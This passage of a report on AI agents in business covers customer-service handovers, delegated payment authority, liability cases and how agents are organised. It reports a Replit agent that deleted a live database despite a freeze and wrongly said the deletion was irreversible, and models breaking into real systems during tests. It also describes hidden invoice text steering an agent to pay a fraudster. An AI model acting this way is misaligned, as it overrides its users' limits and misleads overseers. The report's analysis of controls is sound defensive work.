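Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent, but not how each chat ended, so the comparisons in the table are weaker evidence than the main result. The matching took account of the issue, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, but not what happened later in the chat. The emotional group consists of customers who became upset during the chat, while their matches in the control group include many who never did. Some of the upset customers would have been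 upset with a person too, so the harm done by the agent and the late takeover is probably smaller than the 0.928-point loss. The bias probably runs the other way for the unescalated chats, which went smoothly enough to avoid an alarm, so it is harder to attribute their low ratings to how the chats were selected.

### Late takeovers and reduced effort

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of emotional escalations to timing and effort. The sentiment algorithm tended to transfer chats late, when customers were already angry. Technical escalations and voluntary takeovers happened much earlier. Judging from the paper's averages, the agent had about seven exchanges with the customer before an emotional escalation and about three before a technical one.

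Workers then seemed to put less effort into the late cases. They sent 8.9 messages on average after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. The researchers used an AI model to grade the transcripts and checked its grading against human graders. By the model's grades, workers asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions after emotional escalations, and 44% of them were proactive, compared with 58% after technical ones. Their empathy scores were about the same. Wang and colleagues connect this with *learned helplessness*, the theory that people stop trying when they believe their actions make no difference.

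The theory is plausible, but one fewer message seems too small a change to explain a loss of nearly a full point. Lateness alone could explain much of the loss, since even an excellent worker can't recover the time a customer has spent arguing with software. The pay rules may also explain the low effort. A worker with three chats open earned a quality bonus on some of them but not on the agent's, and would sensibly give more attention to the chats with a bonus. The pay rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because they also applied to technical escalations, where workers tried harder.

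The evidence that voluntary takeovers work better is also weaker than it looks. The loss of 0.524 points comes from only 418 rated chats, and the loss of 0.928 from 446. The gap between the two losses is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Workers also chose which chats to take over and may have picked ones they knew how to fix.

Still, a sentiment alarm goes off only after the customer expresses frustration, and the cause often appears earlier in the transcript. In the refund example, the customer asked for a reason and received an apology, then a statement that nothing was wrong. An alarm that responded when a customer repeated a question, or rejected the agent's first solution, would have gone off before anyone lost their temper. It would also produce more false alarms, and each one would take up a worker's time. Alibaba's experiment doesn't show how many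 false alarms would be worth accepting.

### Specialist supervisors or mixed jobs

Alibaba had the same workers both supervise the agent and serve customers. Wang and colleagues compare this integrated arrangement with a specialised one, in which some workers would only supervise agents and others would only handle chats from start to finish.

Specialists might notice trouble sooner because they have no customers of their own to distract them. They would also get more practice. In the experiment, the 302 workers had 972 emotional escalations in 17 days, or about three each, which is hardly enough to become good at calming people down. But specialists would spend their days with customers who were already angry at a machine, which could exhaust them. They would also lose their knowledge of ordinary customer problems, much as Bainbridge's plant operators lost skills they no longer practised.

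Integrated workers keep their skills and have some easier conversations between the difficult ones. But they are more likely to step in late when an agent's chat is slowly going wrong, because they also have customers waiting for an answer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that neither arrangement is better in every respect. They count the higher ratings in the other chats as a benefit of integration, but the experiment can't establish that because it compared integrated workers with workers who had no agent. If specialists had taken over the supervision, the remaining workers might have given their own customers more attention still. To settle this, a company would have to assign some teams to each arrangement and measure worker turnover as well as ratings, since exhaustion takes longer than 17 days to show.

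A small company may also have too few escalations to occupy a full-time specialist. Each worker in the experiment supervised an average of only about two agent chats a day, so a specialist would need to cover the chats of many such workers. A compromise would be to leave supervision with everyone and send only the emotional escalations to a few experienced people. However, that would add another handover, which an angry customer may not appreciate.

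### When the person keeps the conversation

An earlier experiment at Alibaba involved no handovers, because a worker stayed with the customer throughout. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an AI assistant that drafted text for customer service workers in January and February 2024. At the start of each chat, it suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The worker could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

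Alibaba randomly gave the assistant to about half of 5,940 workers, all with less than a year's experience. Together, the 5,940 workers handled 2.56 million chats during the four weeks. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, and it raised ratings by 0.042 points. Workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat, rather than in none, would raise ratings by 0.184 points.

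The assistant therefore saved much less time than the agent, but the company lost no goodwill by using it. This isn't a direct comparison of the two designs, because the workers and the kinds of problem differed. But the results are consistent with customers minding how the agent conducted the conversation more than the use of AI.

Neither the assistant nor the agent reduced repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant left the company's procedures unchanged, so workers could offer customers the same remedies as before. The agent and the person who took over from it also followed those procedures. Escalation is of limited use when the procedures don't allow anyone to solve the customer's problem.

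The effect also varied widely between workers. Among the fifth with the lowest ratings before the experiment, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.812 points. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.283 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the best workers' routines. When these workers used it, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly after the assistant had finished its part.

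These effects look too large. The top fifth used the suggestions in only 18% of chats, so a fall of 0.283 overall would mean a loss of about 1.5 points in the chats where they used one, which is a lot for the draft of an opening message. Unusually high or low ratings also tend to drift back towards the average, and some of this drift may remain in the estimates despite the study's control group. The disruption is still worth checking for, because a company would most naturally choose experienced workers to take over difficult cases.

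### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known example of a company that moved customer service to AI and then brought people back. In February 2024, according to CX Dive, it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, with an average resolution time of under two minutes.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost, which resulted in "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a group of remote workers who could log in to work much as Uber drivers do. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand people whom Klarna employed through outside contractors. He also wanted customers to know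 that they could always reach a person.

The change was smaller than headlines about a U-turn suggested. The chatbot was still handling two-thirds of enquiries when the pilot began, and Klarna told Fortune that, apart from hiring the freelance customer service workers, it was still not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski later said that the change did not necessarily mean rehiring large numbers of people, according to ITPro's report from a London conference. By November 2025, he said the AI was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of that year, and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Klarna is still extending its use of AI. On 17 November 2026, it opened an assistant for shopping, bookings and returns to a small group of users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users* (2026).

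So Klarna kept the AI and improved the route to a person. It has not published a comparison of service quality before and after, so its public figures can't show whether that worked. CX Dive also reports that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the chatbot's launch, even though the chief executive was complaining about quality. At Taobao, too, customers gave the agent lower ratings, but there was no clear rise in repeat contacts. A company that judges an agent by repeat contacts alone may well miss problems with quality.

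Newer agents may have reduced the dislike. Rolf Njor Jensen, chief technology officer of the online bank Lunar, told Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, that 80% of customer sessions now end without escalation. Customers give the top rating to 70% of those sessions, which he said is more than when people answered everything. These are the bank's own figures, and the comparison favours the AI because it sets the sessions the AI could finish, presumably the easier ones, against all the sessions people used to handle. A fair comparison would include the 20% that the AI passed on.

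### What a good handover must carry

Neither Alibaba experiment varied the information that workers received when they took over a chat, so the requirements below are inferred from what went wrong and have not been tested. The table applies them to the refund example and to an imaginary agent handling the missing purchase order in Suchman's accounts office.

| What the person needs | Refund chat | Overdue invoice |
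|---|---|---|
| Case history | The customer paid 653, received 598 and sent a screenshot | The supplier wants payment for two items from an order of eight, and all eight arrived |
| What the agent tried | It checked that the refund had gone through and told the customer there was no issue | It searched for the purchase order by number and by supplier, but has not contacted the supplier |
| Reason for escalation | It can't explain the missing 55, and the customer has rejected its answer | It has nothing to match the invoice against |
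| Time to act | The customer is waiting but still polite | Payment is due in five days |

The case history spares the customer from starting again, but a full transcript alone isn't enough. Workers at Taobao replied about 20 seconds after each message and had other chats open, so someone who takes over after seven exchanges can't read them all in that time. A short summary would help, but one written by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake. In the refund chat, a summary that accurately reported the agent's conclusion could have read "refund completed, no issue found". The summary should give what the customer claimed and what the records show separately from the agent's conclusion, with the transcript attached for anyone who doubts it.

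A list of what the agent has tried matters most when the worker taking over follows the same procedures as the agent. Without it, the worker may go through the same decision tree and give the customer the same useless answer. The list should include anything the agent has done or promised. Otherwise the worker might issue a second refund, or refuse one the agent had just offered.

A worker who knows why the agent escalated a case knows how to begin. If the request was beyond the agent's abilities, the worker can just deal with it. If the customer is angry, the worker should probably show at once that something has changed, for instance by admitting that the previous answer was wrong. Taobao's algorithms already distinguished these cases, so passing the reason on would take almost no extra work. For an invoice, the agent should name the missing document or permission, because a clerk can't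 tell from "low confidence" what to look for.

A handover note can supply everything the person needs except time. The agent has to transfer the case while the person can still do something about it, and the person has to be free to act. For an unpaid invoice, this means escalating when the search for the purchase order fails, rather than on the morning the payment is due. In a call centre, it means leaving some workers with spare capacity and paying them in a way that doesn't penalise them for spending a long time on a transferred call.

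From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to make a good-faith effort to put customers who ask for a person through to one within 15 minutes, or offer them an appointment within one business day. Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), businesses should also try to keep the total time on hold or in escalation queues to an hour. Penalties are up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can sue.

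The law doesn't specify what information must be passed on in a handover, so a business could comply by connecting the customer to someone who knows nothing about the case. The time limit also starts only when the customer asks for a person, which may be long after the agent has begun to fail. The average chat at Taobao lasted less than eight minutes, so a customer could wait in the queue for twice that long without the business breaking the law.

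The software suppliers Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers into their AI services, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A business therefore no longer pays both Zendesk and a worker for the same conversation, which should make it more willing to escalate. But Zendesk earns more when its AI agents keep a case rather than hand it over, so its customers would be wise to set the escalation rules themselves.

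## What authority should an agent hold, and who answers for its actions?

An agent should hand over a case when it lacks the authority to finish it, so someone has to define that authority beforehand. Delegated authority means the actions an agent may take on behalf of a named person or body, and the limits on those actions. Companies already delegate to employees this way. A buyer might sign orders up to $10,000, and a department head up to $100,000. But limits written for people rely partly on human slowness and caution. An employee who tried to make 300 unusual payments in an afternoon would get tired or nervous, or a colleague would ask what was going on.

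### Limits for an invoice agent

Suppose the company now lets its agent pay small invoices as well as read, match and code them. The figures in this table are invented, but the controls are standard advice.

| Control | Setting for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can read invoices, purchase orders and delivery records, and write draft entries. It can't change the supplier file |
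| Spending limits | $2,000 per payment and $40,000 per day |
| Separation of duties | Someone who neither entered the invoice nor controls the agent approves larger payments |
| Identity | The agent has its own login, linked to the accounts payable manager |
| Logs | The payment system records every action, and the agent can't edit the record |
| Revocation | The manager can switch off the login, and the payment system refuses it within 15 minutes |

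Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its current task requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) found versions of this principle in official guidance from Singapore, the United States and China and in the practices of several large AI companies. They want permissions to change with the task. The invoice agent doesn't need to reach the payment system until it has matched an invoice, so the software could grant access for one payment and then withdraw it.

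*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes setting permissions by how serious an action is and how easily someone can undo it. An agent could have standing permission for routine, reversible work, such as drafting an entry in the accounts. For critical work, it would get access only when needed and only for the length of the task, in some cases after a person had approved. A change to a supplier's bank details belongs in the strict category even though it moves no money, because the next payment may be impossible to recover.

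It is hard to decide what access an agent needs, because nobody chooses its route in advance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list this as an open question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company could start with narrow access and record the requests that the system refuses. If clerks keep fetching the same contracts for the agent, it probably needs to read the contracts folder. Starting with wide access and narrowing it later is harder, because nobody complains about a permission that the agent doesn't need.

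A $2,000 limit per payment does little by itself, because an agent that made 300 payments a day could still send out $600,000. The daily limit of $40,000 reduces this, but the company could lose that much every day until somebody noticed. If the office checks its bank records once a week, about $200,000 is at risk. The company can reduce that amount by lowering the daily limit or checking more often.

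Several copies of an agent can also exceed a limit together. Suppose the daily limit is $40,000, $39,000 has already gone out, and two copies each try to pay $900. If both check the total before either pays, each finds $1,000 left, and the day ends at $40,800. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving the money before it issues a single-use credential for the payment. The slower copy would then find only $100 left and have to wait.

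Separation of duties can fail with an agent even when the records list two names. A clerk who has the agent enter an invoice and then approves it herself has done both steps. An administrator who can edit the agent's instructions and approve payments could also do both. The rule therefore has to cover whoever controls the agent. A second agent could do the approving, but if it runs on the same model, it may miss the same fraud as the first.

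*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes an invoice agent for smaller companies that prepares payments but can't change the supplier file or release money above a threshold. If the agent both prepares and releases payments below the threshold, the company has given up separation of duties for small invoices. This may be sensible, since a person's time can cost more than an occasional $80 mistake. To guard against fraudsters who keep their bills just below the threshold, the company could limit the total paid to each supplier and have someone else check a random sample of payments afterwards.

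### Proving who authorised a payment

In the Ulster County audit, a shared login made it impossible to tell who had approved a transaction. Agents make this problem more common. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. They advise against running an agent through a shared account, or permanently under an employee's login.

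South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, explain how to build a better arrangement from the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons. It uses three tokens, which are signed pieces of data that another system can check for forgery:

- A user token, in which an identity provider vouches for the accounts payable manager.
- An agent token, which identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations.
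- A delegation token, which the manager signs. It refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.

When the agent tries to pay an invoice, the payment system checks the signatures, confirms both identities and compares the payment with the limits. These checks don't depend on the AI model behaving well. The system can then log which agent paid, for whom and under which permission.

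The agent token also lets other systems adjust to what the agent can't do. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal shows it everything a doctor would see, including a video assessment that the agent can't process, so the agent writes a diagnosis without the video. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

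The manager's signature proves that she delegated the authority, but she may not have had it herself. *Provable Authority* deals with this by checking agents against the same company record that governs what employees may approve, so a manager with a $10,000 approval limit can't give an agent a $50,000 limit. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds a time limit. In its example, an owner lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and the permission lapses at the end unless the owner revokes it earlier.

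Revoking an agent's permissions often doesn't take effect immediately. Some systems check a token's signature and expiry time but not whether anyone has cancelled it. If those tokens last a day, the agent can keep making payments for up to a day after the manager switches it off. Using 15-minute tokens limits the delay to 15 minutes. Revocation also has to reach any agents the first has given work to. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting an agent pass on only the permissions a subtask requires, and cancelling permissions along the whole chain when one agent behaves suspiciously.

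A useful log records the payment, the documents the agent consulted, the permission it used, and the version of the model and instructions that were running. The payment system should write the log, because an agent that can edit its own log can erase evidence of a mistake. The agent's explanation is also worth keeping, but Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its result.

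Most of this is still design work. South and colleagues built on well-tested protocols, but they describe a framework, not a trial in a working company. NIST's concept paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and in November the project to demonstrate its ideas was still being planned. NIST staff have also written blog posts, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October. The one finished piece is a more general set of guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which NIST (2026) published in final form in September. The guidelines matter for agents because a thief with an agent's token can do whatever the agent can.

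### Enforced limits and written instructions

A company can tell an agent never to pay more than $2,000, or it can have the payment system refuse larger payments. Instructions are quick to write and can cover matters of judgement, such as being careful with new suppliers. But they work only if the model interprets them correctly and follows them every time.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to alter anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't reverse the deletion, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and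 announced that the product would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

That remedy works however the agent behaves. Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent was still technically able to delete live records. Current models probably follow such instructions more reliably, but an agent that handles 50,000 invoices a year and disobeys once in 10,000 cases would still disobey about five times a year.

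Enforced limits can fail as well. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake that nobody had noticed had connected them to the internet. An accounts office can guard against this by trying forbidden actions with the agent's login before the agent goes live. For example, staff could attempt a payment of $2,001 and a change to a supplier's bank details, and confirm that the system refuses both.

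Even effective limits on an agent's permissions don't stop it from misusing the ones it has. An attacker can trick a program into using its valid credentials on the attacker's behalf, which security researchers call the *confused deputy* problem. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice with hidden text telling the agent that a supplier has a new bank account. If the agent can't edit the supplier file, the money still goes to the old account. If the payment system also requires a matching purchase order and delivery record, an entirely invented invoice fails too. The payment system should therefore enforce this requirement itself, even if the agent has already checked the records.

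South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as which folders an agent can read, from limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report. Software enforces resource limits well, but it is much worse at enforcing an instruction like "query anything unusual", which doesn't correspond to any list of files or functions. They would therefore control access with formal rules and use plain language as guidance within those rules.

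Formal rules are tedious to write, so South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate the manager's wishes into rules, which the manager then reviews. In their example, a user gives an agent access to a project's folders but not the financial ones, and the model blocks a folder called "financials2023". If the rules block only that folder, the agent will be able to open next year's accounts. Keeping new folders closed until someone opens them avoids the problem, but a manager who doesn't program may not see the difference between the two approaches. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss translation errors and that rules go out of date.

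### Singapore's framework

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced what Singapore's government calls the first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework, whose four parts cover limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an update on 20 May added case studies and advice on topics including automation bias and agents from outside suppliers.

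IMDA starts from a similar position to Tomašev and colleagues. In its view, risk depends on what the agent can do, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how independently it works, so an organisation should restrict its tools and access at the planning stage. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a user or a department. The organisation should also record whether the agent acts independently or on behalf of a particular person.

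Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Linking an agent to a department or a supervising agent gives an investigator a place to start. It doesn't identify anyone who can decide to stop the agent outside working hours, so the chain of accountability has to reach a person at some point.

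### Many hands and the nearest person

Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudulent supplier. The AI developer trained the model that failed to detect the fraud, and a software company connected it to the payment system. The IT department set its permissions, the finance manager chose the threshold, and a clerk accepted the new supplier. Each contributed to the loss and can plausibly blame someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials.

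An AI agent's failure can end with nobody taking responsibility, or with most of the blame falling on the person nearest the failure, who had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

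The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car shows how hard it can be to judge how much control someone had. In March 2018 an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had control of the brake and neglected her job, but that job was to watch a system that rarely required her to intervene. Bainbridge had written in 1983 that even motivated people do this kind of monitoring badly.

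The clerk who approves the agent's payments is in a similar position, because her name is on each approval. Koch and Wellbrock warn against using reviewers as "liability buffers". They say a reviewer needs time, clear criteria, access to the evidence, training, and authority to reject the output. A clerk with 100 approvals to get through in a day doesn't have enough time to review each one properly.

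For long chains of agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". At a set point in the chain, an agent must either accept liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent has no money to pay compensation, so accepting liability can only mean that the company behind it accepts it. That could work in a contract between companies, but it changes little inside a single company, where all the agents belong to the same employer. There, the useful part is the requirement to stop and ask.

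### Who paid

The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page on the airline's website, where the policy ruled out such refunds after travel.

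Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal treated this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

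The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information but took no action. Still, a court would have little reason to be more lenient with a company that tried to take back a refund its agent had issued. South and colleagues cite the case as a sign that companies may be liable for what their agents do.

Deloitte Australia repaid the final instalment of its fee for a report because the client, an Australian government department, objected. No court had ruled on the matter. The report cost about A$440,000 and covered the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. After the department published it in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative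 AI model. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations hadn't changed. The department had published the report before an outsider found the errors, so a client's acceptance of work is weak evidence that the work is accurate.

US courts have punished both firms and individual lawyers for citing cases that AI tools invented. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline, which colleagues at K&L Gates used in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The special master, a court-appointed private judge, ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 towards the other side's costs and the cost of the proceedings, but chose not to penalise the individual lawyers. Each firm could have caught the mistake but left it to the other.

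In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama took the opposite approach. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but didn't penalise their firm, Butler Snow. Only one of the three had used ChatGPT, while the other two had let their names go on court papers without checking the citations.

Holding those lawyers responsible doesn't make them a moral crumple zone. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes and refuse to sign a filing, and federal court rules treat a signature as confirmation that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry. A clerk who approves an agent's payments may lack both the time to investigate and the power to refuse.

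In all these cases the organisation or professional that used the AI bore the penalty, and the developer of the model paid nothing. That is reasonable when a company gives bad information to its own customers or clients. It is less obviously right when an agent harms a stranger in a way that its user did not intend and its instructions did not call for.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, managing staff, assessing people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the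 system, keep its logs for at least six months, tell workers before using it on them, and suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments the EU agreed this year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. An ordinary invoice agent does not count as high-risk. It probably would if the company also used it to rate how well each clerk performed, because the high-risk list covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

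The EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in 2025. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence if defective software injures them or damages their private property or personal data. The directive doesn't help a company whose agent sends money to a fraudster, because companies can't claim under it and it excludes purely financial losses.

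The United States has no federal law that assigns liability for agents' actions, so courts apply older rules. One of these, apparent authority, can bind a company to a deal when an outsider reasonably believed that its representative had the power to make it. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how this rule will apply to AI. If it does apply, an internal limit won't always protect the company. For example, the payment system might block a $5,000 payment to a supplier, but a court might still hold the company to the agent's emailed promise to pay. A company should therefore limit what its agent can offer as well as what it can spend, or tell suppliers the agent's limits.

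South and colleagues also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted. Under certain conditions, it lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with an automated system escape the consequences if the system gave them no way to correct it. An agent that takes orders from the public should therefore let customers correct an order before it becomes final.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. If an agent broke into a company's systems, that company could then have a claim against the model's developer. The draft seems less relevant to a company whose own agent pays the wrong supplier. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

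### Does naming an owner help?

Almost everyone who advises companies on agents tells them to name a person accountable for each one. In UNSW BusinessThink's *AI agents as colleagues*, the management professor Mary-Anne Williams says leaders must define who is accountable for outcomes and which decisions need a person's approval. She would first separate the work an agent may carry out from the work where it may only draft or advise. This is expert opinion, as is most of the advice on the subject. Koch and Wellbrock say their framework is not based on a new field study and needs validation. No study described here compares companies that name owners with companies that don't.

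Naming an owner for an agent at least stops everyone from assuming that somebody else is in charge. But the owner can only improve the outcome if they have the time to supervise the agent, the information to know when something is wrong, and the power to stop the agent. Without these, the owner becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

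The easiest thing to check is whether an owner has enough time to oversee each agent. An owner with two hours a week for twelve agents has ten minutes a week for each. That may be enough for an agent that sorts meeting notes, but not for one that pays suppliers.

Giving the owner the information they need is harder. As with Claude Code's approval rate, the owner can't tell from a low override rate whether the agent is excellent or people have stopped reviewing its work, so the owner needs independent checks of a sample of cases. The owner also needs to know when the software supplier changes the underlying model.

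Power is the requirement an agent's owner is most likely to lack. A finance manager who suspects fraud must be able to stop the agent without first persuading the director who promised the savings. The company also needs enough people to handle the invoices while the agent is stopped. If stopping it means missing every payment deadline that week, the owner has formal permission to stop it but can't do so in practice.

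Koch and Wellbrock suggest recording all this in an *agent charter*, a one-page description with eight items. For the invoice agent, it might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Process supplier invoices and pay the small ones |
| Users | Accounts payable clerks |
| Data sources | Invoice mailbox, purchase orders, delivery records |
| Allowed actions | Draft entries, and payments up to $2,000 each and $40,000 a day |
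| Forbidden actions | Changing the supplier file, or approving its own exceptions |
| Owner | Accounts payable manager, with a named deputy |
| Measures of success | Errors found in a weekly random sample, late payments, and time clerks spend correcting the agent |
| Shutdown | Owner or deputy switches off the login, and clerks process urgent invoices by hand |

The forbidden actions probably matter most, and the payment system should enforce them, since an agent can ignore a charter as easily as any other instruction. Writing the charter also tests whether a company is ready to use an agent. Koch and Wellbrock argue that a company shouldn't use one if it can't say what the agent may do, what it must never do, and how people would detect and correct a failure.

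They pair the charter with a RACI (responsible, accountable, consulted and informed) table. Their short version gives each activity one accountable role and a list of people to consult. The business owner is accountable for redesigning the process and monitoring quality, a security manager for permissions, and IT or security for responding to incidents. Senior management decides whether to expand the agent's use.

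This division makes it harder for one person to widen an agent's permissions and then profit from them, but it can delay the response to an emergency. The finance manager who notices a run of false payments is accountable for quality, but only someone in IT, who may have gone home, can stop them. The company can fix this by letting the owner switch the agent off without consulting anyone, while requiring the security manager's agreement to switch it back on. The owner or deputy should then switch the agent off once as a drill, outside office hours, and time how long the payments take to stop.

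## How do several agents and several people coordinate?

An agent charter describes one agent and its owner, but companies increasingly run agents in groups. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. Small error rates add up in a chain that long. If each of 70 agents did its part correctly 99% of the time and nothing caught the mistakes, about half the memos would contain at least one mistake.

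The evidence is poor for the obvious way to organise such a group, which is to copy an office, with a manager that divides the work, specialists that do it, a reviewer, and perhaps a committee for hard cases.

### Copying the organisation chart

Liu calls a group of agents a "partial organizational analogue" because it works like an office in some ways but not others. One difference is that a clerk can fill in the gaps in a manager's two-line instruction from years of shared history, while an agent knows only what is in its instructions, the shared files and the other agents' messages about the case.

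Liu therefore proposes a *contextual transaction cost*, the cost of keeping task information usable as it passes between agents, tools and people. The idea adapts the work of the economists Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson, who used the costs of searching, bargaining and monitoring to explain why one way of organising work is cheaper than another. For a single event, such as a planning agent passing instructions to another agent, the cost is

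CTC = w₁τ + w₂H + w₃C + w₄D + w₅V + w₆G

where τ is the amount of text processed and the delay, H is the handover itself, C is the information lost in summarising, D is the drift in meaning, V is the effort of verification and G is the cost of governance. The w's are weights, and adding up all the events gives the cost of the whole task. Another agent is worth having if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and verification exceed the extra contextual cost, computing cost and governance risk.

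To explore the theory, Liu generated 8,000 artificial tasks that differed in seven respects, such as how easily they divide into parts and how ambiguous they are, and simulated each task under seven forms of organisation. Liu also tested four of the forms with real models on small jobs in software repair, document questions, legal review and literature synthesis. Efficiency here means quality times the probability of success, divided by one plus a weighted cost.

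| Form of organisation | Simulated success | Simulated efficiency | Successes in 12 real runs | Efficiency in real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 39% | 12.8 | 12 | 81.4 |
| Pipeline of specialists | 34% | 8.5 | 10 | 39.9 |
| Manager and subordinates | 28% | 4.9 | Not tried | Not tried |
| Committee that debates | 15% | 0.1 | Not tried | Not tried |
| Market that allocates tasks by contract | 46% | 12.8 | Not tried | Not tried |
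| Shared record of tasks and evidence | 59% | 20.4 | 12 | 45.1 |
| Form that adapts to the task | 64% | 24.2 | 12 | 53.6 |

In the simulation, the three forms that imitate human offices did worst. Liu reports that the shared record and the adaptive form were together 395% more efficient than those three, but the committee's near-zero score inflates the figure. Without the committee, the advantage is about 230%. The committee's average quality was 1.7, compared with 43.8 for a single agent, and a real debate seems very unlikely to lower quality that much.

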